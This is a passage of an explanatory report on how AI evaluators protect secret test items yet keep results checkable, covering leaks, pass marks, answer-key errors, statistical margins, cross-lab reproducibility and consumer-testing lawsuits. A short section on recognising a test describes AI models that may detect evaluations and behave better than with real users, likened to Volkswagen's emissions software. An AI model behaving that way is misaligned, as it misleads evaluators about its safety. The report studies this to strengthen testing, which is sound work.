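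ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, keeps two hidden sets of tasks with different levels of protection. For its ARC-AGI-2 test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The nonprofit uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through the developers' interfaces. It requires every developer to agree not to retain the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. The private tasks decide the final results of its competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to them. They are in effect a reserve that still works if the semi-private tasks leak.

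ARC Prize also limits how often it uses the tasks. It tells developers not to use its tests to improve a model, and it switches off web search during testing so that models cannot leak tasks to the internet. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year its official Kaggle competition will use ARC-AGI-2.

To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on public tasks with scores on semi-private ones. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models normally do better on them. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good at both sets, because neither score can exceed 100%. And in ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap. Comparing scores on old hidden tasks with scores on new ones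 of the same difficulty would be a better check.

Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, is stricter and may refuse to test a model that could already have been exposed to its prompts in an earlier test, according to Truong and colleagues. A consumer group could hardly follow this rule, because it needs to retest popular products after every major update.

### Does disclosing one item ruin the test?

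Showing a developer one item does not destroy a large test, though an evaluator might refuse on the ground that any disclosure would.

The damage from disclosing test items depends on which ones the developer sees. In the invented test described earlier, a chatbot handled 930 of 1,000 prompts correctly. If the evaluator discloses 20 prompts chosen at random, the chatbot will have failed one or two of them on average, so perfect answers to all 20 would raise its next score by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the evaluator instead discloses all 70 failures, which are the items the developer most wants to see, perfect answers would raise the score by seven points and turn a fail into a pass.

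The evaluator can avoid even this damage by leaving disclosed prompts out of the next test. A score based on 980 prompts is almost as precise as one based on 1,000. But if the evaluator removes only the 70 failures, the chatbot has already passed all 930 remaining prompts and would score close to 100% without any changes. The evaluator has to replace the failures with new prompts that are just as difficult.

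It is less clear how much a disclosed item helps a model with items that are still hidden. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated gained nothing on reworded problems, which suggests that disclosure compromises only the disclosed item. In the ArenaHard result, however, a model improved on prompts it had not seen by training on many similar ones. The results may differ partly because of the number of items involved. A developer would learn little about the evaluator's style from twenty crisis prompts, but might learn a great deal from several thousand. Even then, some of the improvement might be real, since a chatbot trained on thousands of varied crisis conversations could also become better at helping people.

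The claim is much stronger for a small test. An evaluator with only 50 prompts on eating disorders cannot disclose 20 of them and still measure that topic well unless it writes replacements first.

### Recognising a test without knowing the questions

Some gaming does not require seeing the items beforehand, because a model may recognise a test from the general look of the conversation. Language models sometimes write, partway through an evaluation, that the conversation may be a test.

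A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, much as Volkswagen's engine software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. But a model that says it suspects a test may not have changed its behavior, because it can consider the possibility and still answer as it would have anyway. Showing that the model can tell tests from ordinary use would also require evidence that it voices this suspicion much less often in real conversations.

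New prompts don't prevent gaming if they look as artificial as the old ones. A test of a consumer product can be recognizable because it uses a new account with no history or sends hundreds of messages about unrelated crises. An evaluator could measure the effect by sending the same disclosure once as an isolated message from a new account and once in the middle of a long, ordinary conversation about homework. If the replies to the isolated message were consistently better, that would suggest that the evaluator's usual method overstates how safe the product is.

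## What can be published when the questions cannot

An evaluator that hides its questions still has to give people a reason to believe the result. Truong and colleagues divide every benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, into content and design. The content is everything that produces the score: the prompts, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key, and the formula that combines individual marks into a total. The design is the explanation of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

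Evaluators would publish a test's design but keep its content private. Without the design, nobody could tell, for example, that a supposed test of general intelligence consisted mostly of programming and factual recall.

### How four tests divide the material

Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. A sceptic can therefore dispute the evidence for the exam's predictive value without seeing a question. The equivalent for a crisis test would be evidence that chatbots with high scores give better help to real users in crisis. Evaluators have difficulty getting that evidence because developers hold the records of real conversations.

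In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, NIST runs companies' software on images the companies never see, and often keeps the images secret even after the test ends. It publishes its procedures and two error rates: how often the software matches two different people, and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. It has also reported differences between demographic groups. Much of the trust in these results comes from NIST being a government body with nothing to sell, an advantage a private evaluator cannot gain by publishing more.

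Scale AI's private SEAL leaderboards are a harder case. The company outlines its methods but publishes neither the questions nor the scoring thresholds. It also sells training data to AI developers, so a client's model might do well because its training data resembles the test. Outsiders cannot rule this out because they can see neither the test nor the training data.

Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything for 42 kinds of task, including prompts, model replies and scoring scripts. Anyone can rerun the tests or look for mistakes, but developers can also train on them. HELM withholds some medical items to protect patients.

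### Can a safety rating hide its pass mark?

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding scoring thresholds, partly because developers knew Chatbot Arena's rating formula and could optimise for it. But elsewhere in the paper they want evaluators to disclose scoring criteria as part of the design, so their advice is inconsistent.

Hiding a threshold does limited harm in a ranking, because a developer can still see which models finished above its own, but it does much more harm in a pass-or-fail test. In the invented test, the chatbot handled 930 of 1,000 crisis prompts correctly and needed 950. If the evaluator announced only that the chatbot had failed, the developer would not know whether it had to overturn five grades or 60. The evaluator could also raise the threshold unnoticed after seeing the score.

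A safety rating with a secret pass mark is barely contestable, and the secrecy protects very little. Publishing the mark does not reveal any of the prompts, and the purpose of a minimum safety standard is to make developers reach it. Secrecy does have some benefit, since a developer that knows the mark is 95% may stop improving at 96%. An evaluator worried that developers will neglect the hardest topics can set a separate minimum for each topic.

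### What an evaluator can release

Each of the following releases helps to answer a different objection, and most of them give something away.

| Release | Objection it helps to answer | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: the number of items by topic and difficulty | Too few or unrepresentative items | A list of topics to prepare |
| Instructions to item writers | Unrealistic items | A recipe for practice items |
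| Scoring rules and pass mark | Wrong definition of failure | Knowledge of what a good reply contains |
| Figures on how often graders agree | Inconsistent grading | Almost nothing |
| Retired or never-used items | Faulty or unrealistic items | Items that no longer count |
| Item-by-item results under code numbers | Wrong grading or a wrong total | Possibly the identity of failed items |

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) release most of this list for a test of 30 languages. Models must spot grammatical errors and translate English sentences into another language and back without losing the meaning. The researchers publish the instructions they send to the models, the procedure for writing and checking items, and the graders' scoring guide. They withhold the live sentences and the notes on intended meaning that graders use.

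Three language models grade the translations. On a sample of 300, their agreement with one another was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.69 for three professional linguists. The models' average grades had a correlation of 0.78 with the linguists' averages. Burkert and colleagues conclude that readers can trust the scores without inspecting the items. That is reasonable for the translation grades, but the figures are not evidence about the grammar test, where the answer key is the linguists' own verdict on each sentence. A wrong verdict would count against every model that answered correctly.

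The researchers also release ten to twenty grammar sentences per language that were never in the live test. These leftover items can be misleading about the test's difficulty, because the researchers chose live sentences that models were likely to get wrong. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the live sentences but 0.94 on a sample not selected this way. Items retired at random from the live test would be a better guide to its difficulty.

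*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems that operate phones and computers recognise private information on the screen. It publishes 121 tasks in full and withholds 120, using the same labelling scheme and scoring scripts for both. A critic can look for mistakes in the public half and use them to estimate how many the private half contains. The researchers withheld tasks because some contain personal information, and such tasks may be harder to label, so the estimate is rough. A random split would avoid this problem.

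The researchers use a fixed procedure to test a developer's model on the private half. They recommend logging the model version, the time, the benchmark version and the number of retries, which would settle most disputes about whether they tested the right version. But they return only total scores, so a developer cannot find out which tasks its model failed.

This matters because the labels are open to argument. When ten people independently labelled the same eleven tasks, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues call this acceptable but acknowledge that the labels need a second review. A developer who could see the labels could probably find some to dispute.

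### Results under code numbers

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the text of every item, the test conditions, each model's reply and its score. To show this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

An evaluator with a secret test cannot publish the prompts, and the replies would often give them away. It can still publish a table of right and wrong answers in which a code number stands for each item. Such a table is enough to calculate two standard statistics:

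- **Difficulty** is the average score on an item across all the models.
- **Discrimination** is the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the others.

Models that do well on other items usually do better on a sound item, so its discrimination is clearly positive. In MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, the researchers found one item with a discrimination of 0.84 and others near or below zero. A value near or below zero can mean that the answer key is wrong, because the stronger models lose the mark by giving the right answer.

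*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses the table of right and wrong answers to flag items that are likely to be invalid. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that even a crude check can work. The researchers flagged every statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, then compared the flagged questions with the original exams. They found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. They needed the exam paper to confirm the errors, but anyone could have flagged the questions from the table alone. An outsider could similarly use the table for a secret test to ask the evaluator to recheck a particular item by number.

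In a safety test, these statistics require results from many products, because a table for one chatbot contains only 930 passes and 70 failures. They also cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a real weakness that all products share. M-GATE contains 25 sentences that models judged correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, and these would look like errors in the key. So would a prompt about an overdose that every chatbot mishandles, though it may be the most valuable prompt in the test.

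The third weakness is that a consistent mistake may not stand out. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that grading errors in AI benchmarks may follow a pattern, which makes the assumptions behind many of these statistics less plausible. If a scoring rule wrongly failed every reply without a telephone number, the results on the affected items would be consistent with one another, and the table would look normal.

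An evaluator testing a single product can make the table more useful by adding the topic, each grader's verdict and the reason for every failure. Suppose the table shows that in 22 of the 70 failures, the invented chatbot sent the user straight to an emergency department but gave no telephone number. The developer could argue that these replies were good, and anyone could work out that accepting them would raise the score to 952, which is a pass.

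The developer could use its own logs to identify the failed prompts. If it can pick out the test accounts, it can search their conversations for replies without a telephone number. The evaluator can make this harder by using broad topics, shuffling the code numbers and issuing new ones for each release. But it should retire prompts that its labels would make easy to find.

### Wrong answers that outsiders cannot find

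The greatest drawback of hidden content is that outsiders cannot check the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 public questions that nearly 1,000 experts helped to write, shows how many errors a key can contain. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and that human experts then reviewed these. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that these reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

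In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, worked with independent experts and used one of its own tools to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

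Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in *Humanity's Last Exam* with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers and said this was normal for tests at this level. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The two sides' figures therefore differ partly because of how much disagreement counts as an error.

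Keeping only the questions that models fail makes this problem worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers in the key. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions remain too, because models almost never give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

When most replies in a safety test are good, grading errors are more common among the recorded failures than among the results overall. If a chatbot gives 950 good replies and 50 bad ones, and graders fail all the bad ones but also 2% of the good ones, then 19 of the 69 recorded failures are grading mistakes.

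In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions affected only the worked explanation, which is not scored. On the corrected test, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43%. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested, and they used model answers to help identify faulty questions. That could have inflated the gains, although experts made the final decisions and Alibaba's model gained no more than its rivals.

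The seven models in the main comparison kept the same order, except that one tie was broken. Errors in the answer key lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so they had little effect on the ranking. They would matter a great deal for a safety rating with a fixed pass mark, because losing eight points to a faulty key can make a product fail.

Outsiders could find all these errors only because the questions were public. Scale AI, which helped to organise the exam, offered rewards for reporting serious errors. But the organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. If they corrected only the public questions, a model that had not been tuned to them would still score lower on the private set because of the errors remaining there, and the difference would look like evidence of tuning.

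A crisis test also has a kind of answer key, the verdicts on which prompts warrant a crisis resource. If the Youth AI Safety Institute's psychiatrists misjudged ten prompts, no published percentage would show it. The Institute could publish how often the psychiatrists disagreed before settling on a verdict, which would at least show how many verdicts were in doubt.

### The cases for full openness and full secrecy

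Some people would publish everything. As Truong and colleagues describe this view, any hidden part of a test may conceal bias and favours those with privileged access, and evaluators should counter contamination by continually adding new questions. Humanity's Last Exam is good evidence for this position, since outsiders found errors that the organisers' reviewers had missed. Another argument, from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, is that developers can filter known test questions out of their training data. But this relies on developers' honesty, because they could use the same filter to game the test.

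New questions are also expensive when clinicians have to write and label them. An evaluator that can afford new questions for every test could publish each set after using it, gaining most of the benefit of openness a few months late. The proposal for item-level releases allows such delays, as well as held-out sets and access limited to verified researchers. Delayed publication works less well for tracking one product over time. The Youth AI Safety Institute could not safely have reused its prompts after the teen launch if it had published them in between.

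Others would hide the scoring guides as well as the questions, arguing that models can memorise almost anything and that an accurate score matters more than a repeatable one. Truong and colleagues reply that people will dismiss a test if they cannot examine its purpose and methods. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably answer that a published design also helps developers. Burkert and colleagues say that an independent team could build a comparable test from their published procedure. A developer could use the same procedure to produce thousands of practice items.

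That is a reason to hold back some of the instructions to item writers, especially templates and worked examples, but a much weaker reason to hide the scoring rules. If the rules describe good replies correctly, a developer that trains its chatbot to follow them in every kind of crisis has done what the evaluator wanted. If the rules are wrong, other people need to see them so they can tell the evaluator.

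## What it takes to reproduce a result on a product that keeps changing

Once an evaluator publishes its scoring rules, outsiders can argue about what the test should count. To check whether the score is right, someone has to rerun the test.

### Three ways to repeat a test

Rerunning a test means sending the same items to the same product again. This shows how much the score depends on random variation in the product's replies, and it can expose mistakes in running the test or tallying the results. An evaluator can rerun its own test without showing anyone the items, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute reused its prompts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. An outsider would need the secret file of items to rerun the test.

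A parallel test uses new items made to the same design. If a chatbot handles 93% of the original crisis prompts and about 93% of a new set, the original score did not come from an odd batch of prompts. An outside group can write its own items from the published topics, instructions and scoring rules, so nobody has to share the secret ones.

The two scores are hard to compare, though, unless the new items are as difficult as the old ones, and a small change in wording can alter the difficulty. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay translation used the more neutral "copy", which affected the reply. An evaluator with a large item bank can avoid the problem by drawing both sets from it at random. An outside group could compare the difficulty of the two sets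 using a downloadable model, which stays the same. The evaluator would run its secret set on that model on its own computers and publish the score, and the group would do the same with the new set. Similar scores would suggest similar difficulty, especially if several models gave the same result.

A second laboratory can also follow the evaluator's written protocol with its own staff, accounts, software and graders. This shows whether the protocol leaves out anything important and whether the result depends on who runs the test. Both laboratories should use the same items, because different items could produce different scores. To keep the live items secret, both could send a few hundred retired prompts to the same product in the same week. If their scores agreed, the second laboratory could go on to a parallel test without seeing the live items.

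### How far chance can move a score

The invented chatbot handled 930 of 1,000 crisis prompts correctly and needed 950. Those prompts are a sample of all the prompts the evaluator could have written to the same design, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range whose method of calculation captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

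( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of correct replies, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 930 correct replies out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 91.2% to 94.4%. This is entirely below the 95% pass mark, so an unlucky draw of prompts is a poor explanation for the failure. With 93 correct replies out of 100, the interval would run from about 86.3% to 96.6%. That includes the pass mark, so the evaluator would not have established that the product falls short.

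With 1,000 prompts, the interval lies wholly below 95% for scores up to 936 and wholly above it for scores from 964. Scores from 937 to 963 don't settle whether the product meets the standard, so an evaluator should announce before the test how it will treat them. Failing every product below 950 is simple but will sometimes fail a product that meets the standard. Failing only products at 936 or below protects developers from bad luck, but it also rewards testing with fewer prompts, because a product could score 91 out of 100 without failing.

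Two honest evaluators will also get different scores. If each uses a fresh set of 1,000 prompts and the true rate is 93%, their scores will usually differ by no more than

1.96 × √( 2p(1 − p)/n ) = 1.96 × √( 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. They will differ by more than that about once in 20 comparisons. A researcher who counted 951 correct replies on her own prompts would have a result consistent with 930, even though one score is a pass and the other a fail. Near the pass mark, comparing the scores is more informative than comparing the verdicts.

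### Repeated prompts and similar prompts

These calculations assume that each prompt is independent and that the evaluator sends it once, but evaluators often send the same prompt several times.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A rerun checks benchmark accuracy and a parallel test checks generalized accuracy, so their margins of error differ.

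Suppose the chatbot always handles 900 of the prompts correctly and has a 30% chance of handling each of the other 100. Its average score is still 930. Let W be the average variance in the result when the same prompt goes out again and again, and B the variance between prompts in the chance of a correct reply. Here W is 0.021 and B is 0.0441. With n prompts and k runs of each, the 95% margins are:

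- for the same prompts, 1.96 × √( W/nk )
- for new prompts, 1.96 × √( B/n + W/nk )

| Runs of each prompt | Margin for the same 1,000 prompts | Margin for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

Sending each prompt ten times gives a more precise score on those prompts but adds little information about others. Suppose an evaluator sent 100 prompts ten times each, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, and counted 930 correct replies out of 1,000. If it forgot this limit, it might report a margin of error of 1.6 points. The correct margin for new prompts would be 4.2 points, and the failure would no longer be certain.

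Similar prompts cause the same trouble. An evaluator might write 100 situations and reword each one ten times. If the chatbot mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle several. When prompts come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the 1,000 prompts are worth only

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)r )

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is 270, and the interval widens to between 89.3% and 95.5%. The invented test needs the equivalent of about 460 independent prompts to establish the failure. A critic could check this if the evaluator published the number of groups and the correlation, and neither figure reveals a prompt.

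How much a model's replies vary depends on the task. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered word problems about simple tables fairly consistently when a question was repeated, but some of these questions were much harder than others. When judging whether an argument was logically valid, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions were closer in difficulty. Repeated runs would therefore be more useful for the logic questions.

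Variation is larger still for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A single chatbot reply involves far fewer steps, so results on a crisis test probably vary less.

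Repeated runs also help the developer. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran 14 models five times on each task point out that two models can have the same score but fail differently. One may fail the same tasks every time, which gives its developer something specific to fix, while the other fails different tasks on each run.

An evaluator working through an API can make replies less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely words. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word. One reason, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that the provider's computers process requests in batches. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) describes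 a small check that ran ten items three times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed starting point for the random numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini still gave inconsistent results, and the researchers dropped them from the study. A consumer group using a chatbot app has less control because it usually can't set the temperature.

### When three institutes ran the same test

Government laboratories had a bigger problem than chance when they tried to reproduce one another's results. *A Pilot Testing Exercise*, published in 2024 by the same network under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. All three used GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and showed the model eight worked examples before each problem. The American and Singaporean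 institutes even used the same eight. Their first scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

The institutes shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the differences to the limit on reply length and the program that extracted the final answer. A short limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and a faulty program can fail to extract a correct one. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. That 6.3-point rise is three times the gap between the invented chatbot's score and its pass mark.

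The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 of the 1,319 problems in the standard test set. Both institutes used the same problems, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap, and some difference in method probably remained.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes chose to prompt the model differently. The British institute gave it basic instructions and scored it at 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step and got 82.7. None of these scores is a mistake, but a protocol that specified only "run SQuAD2.0" would permit all three. In a crisis test, testers would face a similar choice about whether to reply when the chatbot asks a question or start a new conversation.

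The hacking exercises that Seah and colleagues studied had faults. The instructions for one task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a browser, probably because of the test computer's settings. A second laboratory using the same files and settings would have had the same faults, so two laboratories' results can agree closely because they share an error.

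*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by the network. The United States did not take part in the last, in July 2025. All three tested models rather than consumer products. In product tests, accounts, parental links and chat histories would give laboratories many more ways to differ. But the pilot is encouraging in one respect, because the institutes found its faults using public questions. Evaluators of a secret test could look for the same kinds of fault by reading transcripts of retired items together.

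### When graders disagree

Different graders can give the same replies very different scores. Raw agreement between graders can look impressive in a test where most replies pass. Two graders who each passed 93% of replies at random would agree on about 87% of them (0.93² + 0.07²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

If the graders agree on 94% of replies, kappa is only about 0.54, and they disagree on 60 of the 1,000 replies in the invented test. That is three times the number that separates a fail from a pass. An evaluator should therefore report the number of disputed grades as well as the overall agreement.

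In the network's second exercise, Vij and colleagues compared a software grader with human graders on safety prompts in ten languages. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six languages and reached 18.9% in Japanese. In one Japanese set, each of two models gave 400 replies. The software accepted 359 from the first model and 389 from the second, while the human graders accepted 319 and 370. With a pass mark of 95%, the second model would have passed under software grading but failed under human grading.

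Disagreements most often arose when a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The software often treated the warning as enough. It could make the same mistake with a crisis reply that names a hotline and then gives dangerous advice.

The human grades are also an imperfect standard. The Japanese graders could see the software's verdicts and never overturned one that called a reply unacceptable, so they may have deferred to the software. In the next exercise, organisers kept the software's verdicts off the main grading sheet. Seah and colleagues found that disagreement with the human grades ranged from 15% to 36% for one software grader and from 23% to 41% for another, depending on the language. This exercise used long records of an agent's actions, which are harder to judge than a single reply, and the human graders sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious.

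A larger test does not correct this kind of error. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. Two laboratories could do something similar by grading the same few hundred old replies and resolving their scoring differences before either grades a new test.

### Telling a changed product from a changed test

In the invented dispute, the evaluator's corrected score was 935, and a researcher who later sent the same prompts to the updated chatbot got 960. With the mix of easy and hard prompts described above, two reruns on an unchanged product would differ by more than 13 replies only about one time in 20. The 25-reply gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the new version or more lenient grading.

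The researcher can no longer query the old version of the chatbot, but she can tell these explanations apart if the evaluator kept every reply. She grades the old replies herself, without looking at the original grades. If she also gets about 935, the chatbot has probably improved. If she gets about 960, her standards are more lenient than the evaluator's.

This makes full transcripts the most important record of a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping them for both the model under test and any model that grades it, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. A tester of a consumer product needs to keep more:

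- **Time:** the date and time of each conversation, which the developer can compare with its own record of updates, and any version number that the app displays.
- **Account:** every account detail that a repeat would have to match, including when each link to another account became active and what the chatbot could remember from earlier chats.
- **Settings:** the device, the country, the language and every control that a user or parent can change.
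- **Screen:** images of the replies as the user saw them, because copied text may leave out a panel with a hotline number.

An evaluator can keep good records and still miss an update that the developer didn't announce. According to the international network's guide, providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money or limits how much text the model can take in. Faults in the serving software can also make a model worse. The guide suggests running a small set of questions and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, but a large discrepancy is only a reason to investigate.

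A more direct check compares the replies themselves. Suppose a tester asks two interfaces 100 times each to pick a number from 1 to 10. If one picks 7 in 60 replies and the other in 40, the two are probably running something different, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons. For longer replies, the tester can choose a measure of how much two pieces of text differ and proceed as follows:

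1. Send the same prompts many times to both interfaces.
2. Measure the average difference between replies from one interface and replies from the other.
3. Shuffle the labels, so that replies no longer belong to the interface they came from, and measure again.
4. Repeat the shuffling thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the interfaces are not giving the same mixture of replies.

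This check can mislead when one interface is an API and the other a consumer app, because the app's filters and instructions can change the replies even if the model is the same. Similar replies do not prove that the two are identical either, because an update that affected only conversations about self-harm would not change how often a chatbot picks the number 7.

The method is better suited to watching one product over time. An evaluator running a five-week test could send the same harmless prompts every day from similar new accounts and compare each day's replies with those from the first day. A lasting shift would suggest an update, and the evaluator could analyse the conversations before and after it separately. Over five weeks, a threshold that gives a false alarm one time in 20 would produce about two false alarms, so the evaluator should use a stricter one, such as one in 1,000. None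 of this exposes the secret items. Finding out what had changed would require the developer's records or hardware that can prove which software it ran.

Two laboratories can avoid much of the problem by testing in the same hours, taking turns with matched accounts. An update would then affect both sets of results. But each laboratory needs several accounts, because the product version can vary between users.

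Eventually the product changes so much that an old score no longer describes it. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after major model updates or new features such as web search. That later test is a new measurement, so a different score does not show that the old one was wrong.

### What NIST recommends

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers setting objectives, running the test and reporting results, and is intended partly for outside evaluators. The draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with every score and not claiming more than the test supports, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

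The draft treats the number of runs per question as a balance between cost and certainty. Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their case is strongest for agents, whose results vary widely. For a crisis test with a fixed budget, the calculations above favour writing more independent prompts first, then repeating a random sample of them to estimate how much the replies vary.

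The same researchers say the draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing item-by-item results and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator with a secret test could release transcripts from retired items and keep the rest for anyone it later allows to check the grading.

NIST's draft helps less with the product itself. Smith notes that NIST considers automated tests best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for subjective or changing ones. Judging a chatbot's replies to a teenager in crisis is subjective, and the chatbot changes every few weeks. A later draft, AI 200-2, may be more useful here. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments instead of using a standard test. NIST took comments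 on it until October 6.

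## How consumer testers have fared when manufacturers fought back

Manufacturers have long challenged consumer organisations' test results. Some disputes ended in court, where judges examined the tester's conduct, and others ended after someone reran the test in a laboratory. Most of the best-known disputes involved Consumers Union, the American nonprofit that published the magazine Consumer Reports, or Stiftung Warentest, which the German parliament founded in 1964. Stiftung Warentest buys products anonymously from shops, has independent laboratories test them to its specifications, and publishes grades.

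### A loudspeaker review in the Supreme Court

In 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901, a loudspeaker that reflected most of its sound off the walls. The reviewers wrote that individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), Bose objected, and when the magazine refused to publish a retraction, Bose sued for product disparagement, a false statement about a product that reduces its sales.

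The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers rather than about the room, so the sentence was false. The judge did not believe the magazine's engineer, who testified that he had meant the same thing by both phrases, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

In this case, the manufacturer also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the tester knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was true. Despite its name, the standard does not require ill will. The appeals court overturned the award. As the media lawyer James Goodale explains, the judges agreed that the wording was imprecise, but thought that if this counted as actual malice, the standard would "require little more than proof of falsity".

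The Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three. Appeal judges must now examine the evidence of actual malice themselves, even where they would normally defer to the trial court, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*

An AI evaluator could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it finds that 26% of a chatbot's replies to teenagers in crisis named no hotline or professional, and it announces that the chatbot "ignored" a quarter of the teenagers. If most of those replies urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, the announcement would be false even though the count was correct. Under the rule in Bose, an evaluator that chose the word carelessly but honestly would probably not be liable.

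American testers cannot be certain that the actual malice standard protects them. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists, the Supreme Court never directly decided whether the standard applies to product disparagement, because Bose did not contest its use on appeal.

### The Suzuki and Isuzu rollover suits

Unlike Bose, which objected to a phrase, Suzuki accused Consumers Union of arranging the result of a test. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" and wrote that it "easily rolls over in turns". The magazine's drivers had swerved through a marked course as if to avoid an obstacle. According to Suzuki's evidence, the Samurai completed the usual course without tipping, then tipped up on a tighter course that the staff laid out afterward. Suzuki also cited a remark attributed to the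 magazine's editorial director: "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

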